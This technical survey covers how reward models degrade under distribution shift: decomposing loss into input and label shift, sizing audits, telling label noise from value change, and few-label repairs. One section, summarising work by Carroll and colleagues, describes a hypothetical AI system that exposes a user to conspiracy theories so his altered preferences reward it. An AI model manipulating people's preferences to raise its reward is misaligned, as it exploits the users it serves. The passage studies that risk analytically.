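For weekdays and the party, π is 0.2 for lightly dirty floors and 0.8 for heavily dirty ones, and the shared distribution has equal numbers of each. These weights are less extreme than full importance weights, so 1,000 weekday labels have an effective sample size of 640 instead of 308.

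### A worked case

Suppose a chatbot's reward model disagrees with people on 10% of held-out comparisons. The company launches the chatbot in a new market, collects audit labels there, and finds these losses:

| Inputs | Labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled condition | Old | 0.10 |
| Shared | Old | 0.14 |
| Shared | New | 0.29 |
| New condition | New | 0.33 |

The loss has risen by 0.23, of which 0.04 comes from harder shared inputs, 0.15 from changed labels and 0.04 from rare or unseen inputs. Nearly two thirds of the rise comes from people judging the same responses differently. Reweighting the old labels cannot remove that part, so the company should find out what its new users want before adjusting the weights.

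In one scenario that would produce these numbers, the questions change from 80% everyday and 20% technical to 20% everyday and 80% technical. The model's error rate under the old labels is 7.3% on everyday comparisons and 20.7% on technical ones. Under the new labels, both rates are 15 percentage points higher.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts its analysis with a simpler method that splits the rise into two parts. The method first changes the inputs while keeping the old labels, and then changes the labels. Here, the old labels give a loss of 0.18 on the new mix of questions, so the inputs account for 0.08 of the rise and the labels for 0.15. DISDE gives the same split because the labels changed equally for both kinds of question. If they had changed more for technical questions, the simpler method would have attributed more of the rise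 to the labels than DISDE would, since technical questions are more common in the new mix than in the shared one. The simpler method also needs old labels for every kind of input in the new condition, while DISDE needs them only for the shared inputs.

Both methods measure changes in loss, so they can miss changes in preferences. For example, a reward model might always prefer long answers. The original labelers wanted long answers about cooking and short ones about travel, and the new users want the opposite. If the two topics are equally common, the model is wrong half the time for both groups, so the changed-labels term is 0 even though every preference has reversed.

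Comparing the labels avoids this problem. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) trains one classifier to identify the condition from the input alone and another to identify it from the input and the label. Oda measures concept shift by how much the label reduces the classifier's cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. Under pure covariate shift, the label adds no information about the condition beyond what the input gives, however different the inputs are, so the measure is exactly 0.

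The robot meets the same mix of floors after the party and at night, so a classifier that receives only the floor can do no better than chance, and its cross-entropy is ln 2. A second classifier that also receives the owner's label identifies the condition perfectly, so its cross-entropy is 0. Dividing the difference by ln 2 gives a measure of 1, which means that the owner's labels differ between the two conditions for every floor. If the first classifier is poorly trained, the measure can be too high, and if the second is poorly trained, it can be too low. The second classifier learns from audit labels, and a small audit may not provide enough of them.

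### Cases with a known cause

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on US census data, using shifts whose causes they knew. In the first case, they trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs and applied it to Maryland, where its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. They had deliberately left education out of the model's inputs, although it affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. In two other cases, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, or too many of them, and the test population included all ages.

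| Training data | Harder shared inputs | Changed labels | Rare or unseen inputs | Remedy and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education: 61% to 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Add samples from all ages: 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight: 69% to 80% |

The three middle columns give points of accuracy lost, with standard errors below 1 point. DISDE attributed most of the loss to the right kind of shift each time. The Maryland case also shows that the old data can still be useful when the changed-labels term is large. Adding the missing variable to the West Virginia data was enough, without training on any Maryland labels. This worked because the West Virginia data included people with every level of education. It would not work for the robot, whose labels include no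 floors near a sleeping person.

In the last row, the term for rare or unseen inputs accounts for most of the loss, yet reweighting the old data worked well because older people were rare in the training data, not absent. The term doesn't distinguish between the two, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that new data is needed, and the designer should check overlap before paying for labels.

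DISDE can also help explain why a remedy has failed. Cai and colleagues applied it to models that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward. With ordinary training, changes in the distribution of the model's learned features reduced accuracy by 7.4 points, while changes in how those features related to the labels had almost no effect. A second model was trained to learn features with the same distribution in both periods. For that model, changes in the feature distribution reduced accuracy by only 1.7 points, but changes in how the features related to the labels reduced it by 5.3, so the total drop was nearly as large. Matching the features can create a concept shift, as Zhao's group described in theory.

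### Inputs that nobody labeled before

Suppose again that after the party, half the floors are covered in broken glass, which never happened on the labeled weekdays. The robot vacuums one of these floors and the owner objects. The owner might have objected on a weekday too, in which case the model never learned about glass. Or the owner might object only because guests are still in the room. The audit cannot tell which explanation is right, because there is no weekday label for glass to compare with the new one.

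DISDE attributes the whole loss on these floors to rare or unseen inputs, even if values have changed. The classifier identifies glass as new, so 1 − π(x) is close to 0 and the floors contribute almost nothing to the changed-labels term. A small changed-labels term is therefore evidence of stable values only for inputs that occur in both conditions. Either way, the immediate remedy is to label some of the floors that have glass. The cause matters later, when the designer decides whether the new labels also apply on weekdays.

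Chen and Xia's DataShifts algorithm estimates both kinds of shift from samples by pairing nearby inputs, even when the inputs don't overlap. In the glass example, it would compare the owner's objection with weekday labels for the most similar floors. The result is informative only if the owner would have treated those floors alike on a weekday, and nobody has tested that.

DISDE is not valid when the two conditions share no inputs, as would happen at night if the designer told the classifier whether someone is asleep. Cai and colleagues allow the designer to define the shared distribution with any features, so the designer could use only the state of the floor. The decomposition then attributes the entire increase in the robot's error rate, from 0 on weekdays to 100% at night, to changed labels. The designer can next add context variables one at a time, as long as the conditions still overlap.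 If adding "guests are about to arrive" brings the changed-labels term close to 0, a change in how often guests come probably explains the difference.

### How many audit labels to collect

The cheapest useful audit asks only whether the reward model is often wrong in the new condition. If it disagrees with people at a rate p, the chance that n random audit labels include no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

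$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With 60 labels and no disagreements, the limit is about 4.9%. Similar calculations cover audits that find a few:

| Audit labels | Disagreements | Upper limit on the disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

A low limit means that neither shift has often made the model wrong, so the designer may not need to look for a cause. Some disagreements will be label noise, so the limit tends to overestimate the harm from shifts.

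The limit applies to the new condition as a whole, so the reward function can be wrong on every input of a rare kind without changing the limit much. If 2% of prompts are about medication, there is a 30% chance that none of the 60 labels is for one of them. A designer who cares about those prompts has to sample them separately. The audit should also use responses from the current language model. The designer must choose the number of labels in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good would make the 95% figure false.

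Finding the cause of a high loss takes more labels than measuring the loss. Suppose the company in the chatbot example has 1,000 held-out old labels. With 60 random audit labels, 12 would be for everyday questions and 48 for technical ones, and reweighting them to the shared distribution leaves an effective sample size of 38. The changed-labels term of 0.15 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.14, so the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to almost twice the estimate. With 240 audit labels, the margin falls to about 0.075. The company could also label equal numbers of everyday and technical questions, which matches the shared distribution and so loses less information to reweighting.

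Singh and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no test is often more feasible than an estimate when data are limited. Their method tests separately for changed inputs and changed labels, checking whether performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance in any sufficiently large subgroup. A domain expert sets the tolerance and the minimum subgroup size in advance. The test can catch problems that an average hides. In their example, a hospital readmission model is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, but its accuracy may drop much more for some subgroup of patients.

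If the test finds such a subgroup, a second stage checks whether a shift in just a few variables could explain the loss. It keeps every explanation the data do not rule out. With few labels, it can rule out very little, so a long list of possible causes may only mean that the sample is small.

### Using many predictions with few labels

A language model can predict thousands of labels for the price of a few human ones. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, use such predictions to strengthen a test for concept shift. The test imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that people's labels have not changed. At each step:

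1. The designer collects a small batch of labels and a larger batch of unlabeled inputs from the new condition.
2. A model fitted to the labeled batch predicts labels for the unlabeled inputs, and the designer computes a score that rises with the number of predicted 1s.
3. The designer repeats the second step on many datasets drawn from the old condition.
4. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by the new batch's score divided by the average score of all the datasets, including the new one.

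If nothing has changed, the new batch is interchangeable with the others, so the gambler gains nothing on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The designer can therefore check after every batch and stop when the wealth reaches 20, without fixing the number of labels in advance. If each new batch scored 20% above the average, this would take 17 batches.

The predictions depend on the new labels, so the unlabeled inputs only help the test get more information from those labels. The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the predictions are inaccurate, but if they are useless, the test is unlikely to detect a shift.

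The concept-shift version is valid only if the mix of inputs is the same in both conditions. If the designer compared all of the robot's night floors with its weekday floors, the test might detect the extra dirt instead of a concept shift. The designer could match the weekday mix by sampling night floors so that 80% are lightly dirty. The test checks for an increase in 1s, so here a 1 should mean that the owner objects to vacuuming.

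In one experiment, Tenzer and colleagues tested whether one language model was more accurate than another on at least one of two sets of math questions, using 10 labeled and 90 unlabeled answers per step. Adding their test to existing ones raised the chance of detecting the difference at a given step. In simulations, the gain was largest when the inputs were only weakly related to the labels. They deliberately chose small differences because ordinary tests find large ones quickly. Their simulations used 15 labels per step for up to 500 steps, or up to 7,500 labels in total. The method is thus better suited to continuous monitoring than to a single audit of 60 labels.

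Prediction-powered inference averages a predictor's outputs over all the unlabeled inputs and uses human labels to correct for the predictor's errors. It works best with many unlabeled inputs and a fairly accurate predictor. A company with a good automated judge could use it to estimate the disagreement rate more precisely from the same number of audit labels.

### Reading published accuracy drops

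Researchers often report that reward models lose accuracy on new data. The drop may come from unfamiliar inputs or different values, depending on what the study held fixed. LeVine and colleagues changed the language of the text. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, changed the prompts in one test and the entire dataset in another. Le and colleagues also changed the dataset.

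| Study | Change in the inputs | Source of the test labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVine and colleagues | Translated from English | Apparently the original labels | 72.3% to 64.4% |
| Lin and colleagues, controlled test | Reddit posts to news articles | Same labelers | Implicit reward less accurate than explicit |
| Lin and colleagues, mixed test | Five other datasets | People or GPT-4, depending on the dataset | Average drops of 3.4 to 14.2 points for explicit models |
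| Le and colleagues | HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data | Different labelers and procedures | 79.3% to 61.0% |

The translation study comes closest to pure covariate shift. Its reward model judged summaries, and its accuracy fell to 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. The paper describes no new labeling, so the translations apparently kept the preference labels from the English summaries. If so, a change in people's values cannot explain the drop. Poor translations might explain some of it, because a mistranslated summary may no longer be the better one.

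In the same study, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words. They doubt that the original preferences still hold when many words have changed, so the accuracy on heavily altered text is hard to interpret. Reward models have improved since 2023, but they are still sensitive to edits. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), all ten kinds of change to prompts and responses had statistically significant effects on a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

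Lin's group studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a reward, based on how much more probable it makes a response than the original model did. In the controlled test, the group trained both this implicit reward and an ordinary, explicit reward model on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The same labelers had judged both kinds of summary, so a loss of accuracy would most likely come from the unfamiliar text.

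The study's headline result, a mean drop of 3% and a maximum of 7%, appears to measure how far the implicit reward fell behind the explicit one on new data, not how far either fell from its accuracy on familiar data. In the mixed test, the gap between the two averaged 2.8 points across nine combinations of language model and training set. Accuracy fell much more between familiar and new data, by an average of 10.4 points for explicit rewards and 13.2 for implicit ones. These falls cannot be attributed to one cause because the prompts, responses and judges all changed. The gap between the two methods is easier to interpret because both were tested against the same labels, but it may not hold for every shift. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found implicit rewards less robust than one type of explicit model to changes in wording, but as good or better when the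 subject area changed.

In the study by Le's group, a Llama reward model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels lost 18.4 points on Anthropic's data. The same kind of model trained directly on Anthropic's data reached only 72.6% there, so 6.7 points of the drop arise because that test set is harder even for a model trained on matching data. The other 11.7 points come from training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic's data.

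That drop in performance could come from either shift. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic's data. HelpSteer3 collected graded preferences from several people per comparison, while Anthropic's labelers simply chose between two responses. Le and colleagues state that their experiments cannot separate these factors. An audit could separate them by having HelpSteer3's labelers judge a sample of Anthropic's comparisons. Their disagreements with the original labels would show how much the two groups' judgments differ on the same inputs.

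## Telling changed values from noisy labels

HelpSteer3's and Anthropic's labelers would disagree on some comparisons even if both groups wanted the same things, because people do not always give the same answer to the same question. Audit labels can be inconsistent for the same reason. A designer who finds that new labels contradict old ones first needs to know how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed.

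### A baseline from repeated items

To measure this, the designer asks the same people to judge some of the same inputs twice in the labeled condition. Suppose they contradict themselves on 10 of 100 repeats. In the new condition, they contradict their old labels on 12 of 100 inputs. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{100}+\frac{0.10\times 0.90}{100}}\approx 0.044$$

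or 4.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +11 points, so the data are consistent with no change at all and also with a fairly large one. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points would take about 3,800 labels of each kind.

Noise also hides part of any real change. If repeats disagree at a rate b and the new condition reverses a share s of people's preferences, the expected rate of disagreement between old and new labels is

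$$d = b + s(1-2b)$$

When a preference has reversed but exactly one of the two labels is a slip, the labels agree and the reversal goes unnoticed. In the example, 12% = 10% + 0.8s, where s is the share of preferences that reversed, so the best estimate of s is 2.5%. If repeats disagreed 30% of the time, reversing a tenth of all preferences would add only 4 percentage points to the disagreement rate.

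The formula assumes that people are equally careful in both conditions. Suppose the robot's owner mislabels 5% of floors by day and 10% when half awake at night. Repeats then disagree 9.5% of the time by day and 18% at night. A day label disagrees with a night label 14% of the time, even if the owner's values haven't changed. DISDE would also count the extra errors at night as changed labels. The designer can avoid this mistake by collecting repeats in both conditions, because without a shift the day-night disagreement rate should be close to the average of the two repeat rates.

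How consistently people repeat their own judgments varies too much between tasks for a designer to borrow a baseline from another task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" ones. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and their ratings of repeated pairs differed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

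Those steady raters still disagreed with each other. Their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.61 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. So if new people label the audit, the baseline has to come from different people judging the same inputs in the labeled condition. The wording of the question should also stay the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested questions worded to make people's answers fit a particular mathematical model of preference. One such question led to near-optimal learned behavior more often than a control question did, so rewording the question for the audit may change the labels even if people's values haven't changed.

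### The kidney-allocation study

The largest of these repeat studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), introduced no new condition. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and life years gained from a transplant. Each session had 60 comparisons, and people could take part in up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

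Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. The researchers defined response stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1. On average, people gave the less common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other. These percentages are not directly comparable with the repeat rate b, because someone who gives the less common answer 10% of the time will give two different answers on about 18% of repeats.

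A second measure, model stability, uses all 60 answers. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a logistic model that predicts the choice from the patients' features. They applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random comparisons and corrected the rate of agreement for chance:

$$\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Two models score 0.7 if they agree on 85% of comparisons when chance would give 50%. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

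Splitting people at the median of each measure gave four groups:

| Answers to repeats | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Same, but started with more complex models |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, with changing weights |

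People with less stable answers were harder to predict. Bradley–Terry models trained on individuals' answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. This comparison is partly circular, because inconsistent answers are hard to predict by definition. The trend over time is more informative, because a constant level of noise raises the error rate but does not make it grow. The researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In the last group, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions. Assuming the regression used natural logarithms, the fitted error rate for models trained on the first session rises from about 27% at the 10th later question to 31% at the 240th in the last group, and from about 15% to 17% in the first group.

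People's answers therefore drifted slightly within about a week, although the task had not changed. An audit done months after the original labeling will include such drift. To separate it from the effect of the new condition, the designer can have some people relabel inputs in the old condition during the audit.

### Why a changed model is better evidence than changed answers

A single flipped answer is weak evidence that someone's values have changed, because people flip most often when two options are nearly tied. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone who scores one option 0.2 above another picks it 55% of the time, so their answers to the same question asked twice differ almost half the time even if their values stay the same. With a gap of 2, the answers differ 21% of the time. Keswani and colleagues also found that people were less stable on comparisons that models fitted to their own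 answers scored as close.

When a model is fitted to many answers, random flips partly cancel because they go in different directions, while a change in values pushes many answers the same way. For example, someone who starts to care more about waiting time will switch to the longer-waiting patient in many comparisons, including some that were not close before.

But a model fitted to 60 answers is noisy too. Suppose a person has fixed values but gives different answers on 18% of repeats, and the differences between patients on the eight features are independent and normally distributed. A standard large-sample approximation implies that models fitted to two of this person's sessions would disagree on about 12% of new comparisons from noise alone. The two measures in the kidney study were also strongly correlated (0.65), as they would be if noise affected both.

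A designer can also get a baseline for the models by fitting one to each half of a single session and checking whether models from different sessions disagree more than those two do. The direction of the change matters too. Keswani and colleagues report that feature weights in the least stable group shifted more and more over the sessions (a correlation of 0.74), but their measure adds up the changes between successive sessions, so it would rise even if the weights wandered back and forth instead of moving steadily away from where they began.

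The 49 people who were consistent on the repeats but had unstable models are better candidates for a real change in values. Even for them, the fitted model shows only that their choices follow a different pattern, not why.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to work out the reasons from the content. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated language models' responses on a 100-point scale, and looked for cases where one person had rated the same response to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them into four categories:

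| Category | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a judgment on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the response or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
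| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The counts are small and cover only people who had already contradicted themselves, so they can't be used to estimate how common each category is among labels in general. The researchers also relied on judgment to sort the cases. They classified all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to decide. The earlier conversation may also have differed even when the prompt, response and model matched, so a hidden context variable could explain some of the gaps.

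Constructed preferences are the most troublesome category for someone auditing a reward model. A neutral reply about a celebrity can seem balanced or evasive, and its rating depends on which impression the rater has. In the labeled condition, this variation looks like noise. If the new condition regularly prompts one of the two impressions, for instance because the users are journalists who want direct answers, the same instability becomes a concept shift.

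The paper's broader figures cannot replace a repeat baseline, because both come from pairs selected for similar prompts, and people may well rate different responses differently. The paper reports a gap of 15 points or more in 19.9% of 683 similar pairs in PRISM, and gives about 55% for a much larger pool. In the first pool, 135 pairs had identical prompts and a large gap, but only 65 of these also had identical responses.

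Discarding inconsistent labelers can look like a change in values. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a designer who filters the audit labels but not the old ones could mistake the filter's effect for a concept shift.

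### Which changes the reward should follow

Even with a perfect measurement of how labels changed, the designer would need to know why they changed to decide whether the reward should change with them.

Fatigue is the easiest case. If the robot's owner gets tired and starts marking every floor "leave it", the owner still values clean floors, and the earlier answers should return after a rest. In practice, though, fatigue can be hard to recognize. The people in the kidney study who came to rely on fewer features may have been saving effort, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues would ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. They conclude that designers cannot distinguish the two from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well.

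New information can change what people choose without changing what they ultimately want. The owner might stop wanting the floor vacuumed at night on learning that the neighbors can hear it. The designer can test this explanation by telling people the same fact in the labeled condition and checking whether their labels change in the same way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the common approach of aiming for the preferences a person would have if better informed. The designer can extend this to what the person would want after thinking harder, for example by showing the owner both of their answers on a later day and asking which one they stand by.

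Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this approach fails when values really change. Tastes drift, and people choose new ways of life or adapt to bad circumstances. An owner whose robot has vacuumed every night for a year may stop objecting because they have given up on sleeping well. Their newer preference is no better informed than the earlier one.

Labels can change with the stage of the work even when the goal stays the same. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied people who scored an agent continuously for five or ten minutes while it learned a game. Ji and Chen suggest that raters reward exploration early on and penalize it later, when they expect the agent to pursue the goal. As evidence, they show that similar behavior received very different scores, but noise alone could also explain this. Their method compares only behavior from the same five seconds and treats small differences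 in score as ties. This removes most of the drift, whatever its cause, but does not show which standard the finished agent should meet.

### When the system causes the change

Suppose the robot's app sends the owner a photo of every crumb, and after a month the owner wants the floors vacuumed at night. The owner's answers are consistent and the fitted model has clearly changed, so every test in this section would correctly detect a concept shift, but the robot would now be satisfying a preference that the app's photos helped to produce.

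*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem by making the person's reward function part of the state that an AI system's actions can change. In its main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob's original self rates the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. A system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them breaks even after two exposures, so over any longer period its best plan is to convert him.

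Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count:

| Preferences that count | Argument for them | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Those held at the end | People judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
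| Those held at the start | The system seems to gain nothing by changing them | They lock the person in, and influence can still pay |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | They leave room for natural change | The system cannot help the person improve on that path |
| Those held at each moment, with a ban on altering their natural course | The ban rules out influence | Often only inaction satisfies the ban |
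| Those held now, looking one step ahead | The system ignores future gains from influence | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | It works if the choice is right | Someone has to make that choice |
| All those the person could come to hold | No version of the person does worse than under inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Continuing to use a reward model fitted to old labels resembles the third row. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Refitting the model to the latest labels is not neutral either, because it gives authority to later preferences, which the system may have shaped. Regular refitting does not solve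 the problem, because a person the system has already influenced may ask for more of the same.

The paper also explains why more data or better mathematics cannot settle whether a change in someone's values is acceptable: the answer depends on facts that the reward functions do not contain. If the numbers in the Bob example stay the same but the story behind them changes, the same influence can seem welcome, as it might in therapy or education, which both exist to change people.

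The last row of the table, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal for avoiding that judgment. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful, since any system that people use will influence them. Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is too strong, because the rule rejects inaction if another policy is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one. But in the Bob example, inaction is the only policy that qualifies, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

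Kanwal and Tran would permit influence within limits. One limit caps the conflict a system may create between a person's short-term wants and long-term values. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, does not reject what happened. This second limit has the same weakness as the second row of the table, since Bob the believer would approve of his conversion. Kanwal and Tran also call for bounds on manipulation, which would have to rule out cases like Bob's. Their proposal is a theoretical sketch without experiments, and someone would still have to decide how much conflict or manipulation is too much.

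Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Carroll, propose that an AI assistant aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than treat preferences as the target. Those standards include letting a person's values grow without manipulating them. Labelers would then judge whether a good assistant would have sent the photos of crumbs, instead of whether the owner now wants the floor vacuumed. People can disagree about that too, and these answers will need their own repeat baseline.

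## Repairing a reward when values differ

A designer who decides that the reward should follow a change in values needs information beyond the old labels. The table lists four repairs, in decreasing order of how much new information they need.

| Repair | New information | Assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a correction | Tens of new labels | The change follows a simple pattern | Remaining errors differ by kind of input |
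| Show the model examples | Up to about 32 new labels | The model can work out a new person's values from a few choices | Accuracy levels off as examples are added |
| Describe the context | A sentence or a written policy | The model knows how that context affects values | Scores barely move when the description changes |
| Choose among candidate rewards | One or a few answers | The right candidate is on the list | The chosen candidate gets other new labels wrong |

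### Fitting a correction to new labels

At night the robot's owner values vacuuming 1.2 less on both kinds of floor. A designer who suspects a uniform change can keep the old reward model and add a single number b to every score:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f_{\text{old}}(x) + b, \qquad \hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i - f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big)$$

The estimate is the average gap between the night labels and the old scores. If the labels have a noise standard deviation of 0.5, 25 of them give a standard error of 0.5/√25 = 0.1. The corrected score for a heavily dirty floor will be close to −0.2. There is about a 2% chance that it will be above 0, in which case the robot would still vacuum. Even if all 25 labels come from heavily dirty floors, the correction will also repair the scores for lightly dirty ones.

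This works only if the drop is the same for lightly and heavily dirty floors. Suppose a lightly dirty floor takes a few seconds to clean, so the noise lowers its value by only 0.1. Vacuuming it is still worth 0.1, but the corrected score is −1.0, and the designer can't detect the mistake from labels on heavily dirty floors. The designer has to label both kinds of floor and compare the two offsets. With 25 labels split about evenly, the difference between the offsets has a standard error of 0.2, which is small enough to detect a gap of 1.1 but not one of 0.2. The designer would need 100 labels to estimate this difference as precisely as 25 labels estimate a constant offset.

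A constant offset to a chatbot's reward would cancel out of every comparison, so the correction has to depend on something that differs between the two responses, such as length. If the new users differ only in liking brevity more, the designer can add β times the length to the old score and estimate β from new comparisons. Corrections with more parameters can capture more complicated changes, but they need more labels.

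In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a few labels help when p(r | x) changes. They used US census data to predict whether people had a high income, had moved in the past year or had public health insurance. They trained on 20,000 people from one state and tested on another, which gave 7,650 pairs of states across the three tasks. Using DISDE, they attributed most of the lost performance to changes in p(r | x) rather than changes in the inputs.

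A language model turned each person's record, written out as text, into a vector, and a small neural network made the prediction from that vector. For predictions about public health insurance, fine-tuning the small network on 32 labels from the new state raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false positives and false negatives, by 1.2 points on average. The gain was 5.4 points in the 500 pairs of states with the largest changes in p(r | x).

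In total, the method used 64 labels, 32 for fine-tuning and 32 for choosing the training settings. Zeng and colleagues also tried using all 64 to choose settings. Using half of them for fine-tuning was clearly better for insurance and moving, but only marginally better for income. The labels in these tests were facts about people. Human preferences are usually noisier, so a reward model may need more labels for the same gain.

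*One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies few-label adaptation to reward models. It trains a model on comparisons from many users, then adapts it to new ones. In its tests on summaries of Reddit posts, it used 50 comparisons from each new user. Le and colleagues used no labels from the second dataset, even for tuning, so they measured the losses a designer faces before any repair.

### Showing the model a few examples

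A designer can also leave the reward model's parameters alone and put the new labels in its input, an approach called in-context learning.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* presents its negative result on this approach as a general limit, but its theorem covers only a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention mechanism in language models, with most of its parameters fixed. The theorem proves that, for some populations, this model will get at least one person's choice probabilities wrong, however many examples it is given.

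The proof rests on how the model uses the examples. Let φ be the difference in features between two options, and let z be 1 or −1 depending on which one the person chose. For a new pair with feature difference φ_q, the model predicts

$$P = \sigma\left(\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,\phi_l\Big)^{\!\top} U\,\phi_q\right)$$

where U is a matrix learned from earlier people. The model averages the new person's choices and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, the average choice does not rise in proportion to the strength of the preference.

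For example, suppose each pair of answers differs by one unit in either brevity or humor, and everyone in training gave each feature a weight of 1 or −1. Someone with a weight of 1 on brevity picks the briefer answer 73% of the time, so their average choice on those pairs is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The model learns to multiply this by 2.16, which gives the correct weight of 1. A new person with a weight of 4 picks the briefer answer 98% of the time, for an average of 0.96. The model estimates their weight as 2.09 and predicts they will do so 89% of the time. If this person's weight on humor is 1, they would prefer one unit of brevity to three units of humor, but the model would predict the opposite. More examples would not help, because the averages are already accurate.

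Under the paper's assumptions, the frequency of a person's choices preserves the strength of their preferences. With enough data, ordinary logistic regression on the new person's choices would therefore recover the weight of 4. This contradicts the paper's explanation that the labels are at fault because binary choices discard preference strength. The theorem therefore shows a limit of one simple model and does not rule out in-context adaptation by a larger one.

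The paper's remedy is to record how long people take to decide. It assumes that a person's leaning drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, Δ, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. The average choice and the average decision time t are then

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\right), \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = 2\Delta$$

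People decide faster when they have a strong preference, and the ratio is proportional to Δ, so one fixed matrix works for everyone. The guarantee requires averaging each choice and decision time over many people who share the same reward function, so it is hard to apply to a single new user.

The paper tested the idea on simulated people and on 42 real participants choosing between pairs of foods. The table gives accuracy for types of people not included in training.

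| Test | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear attention | 78.3% | 89.1% |
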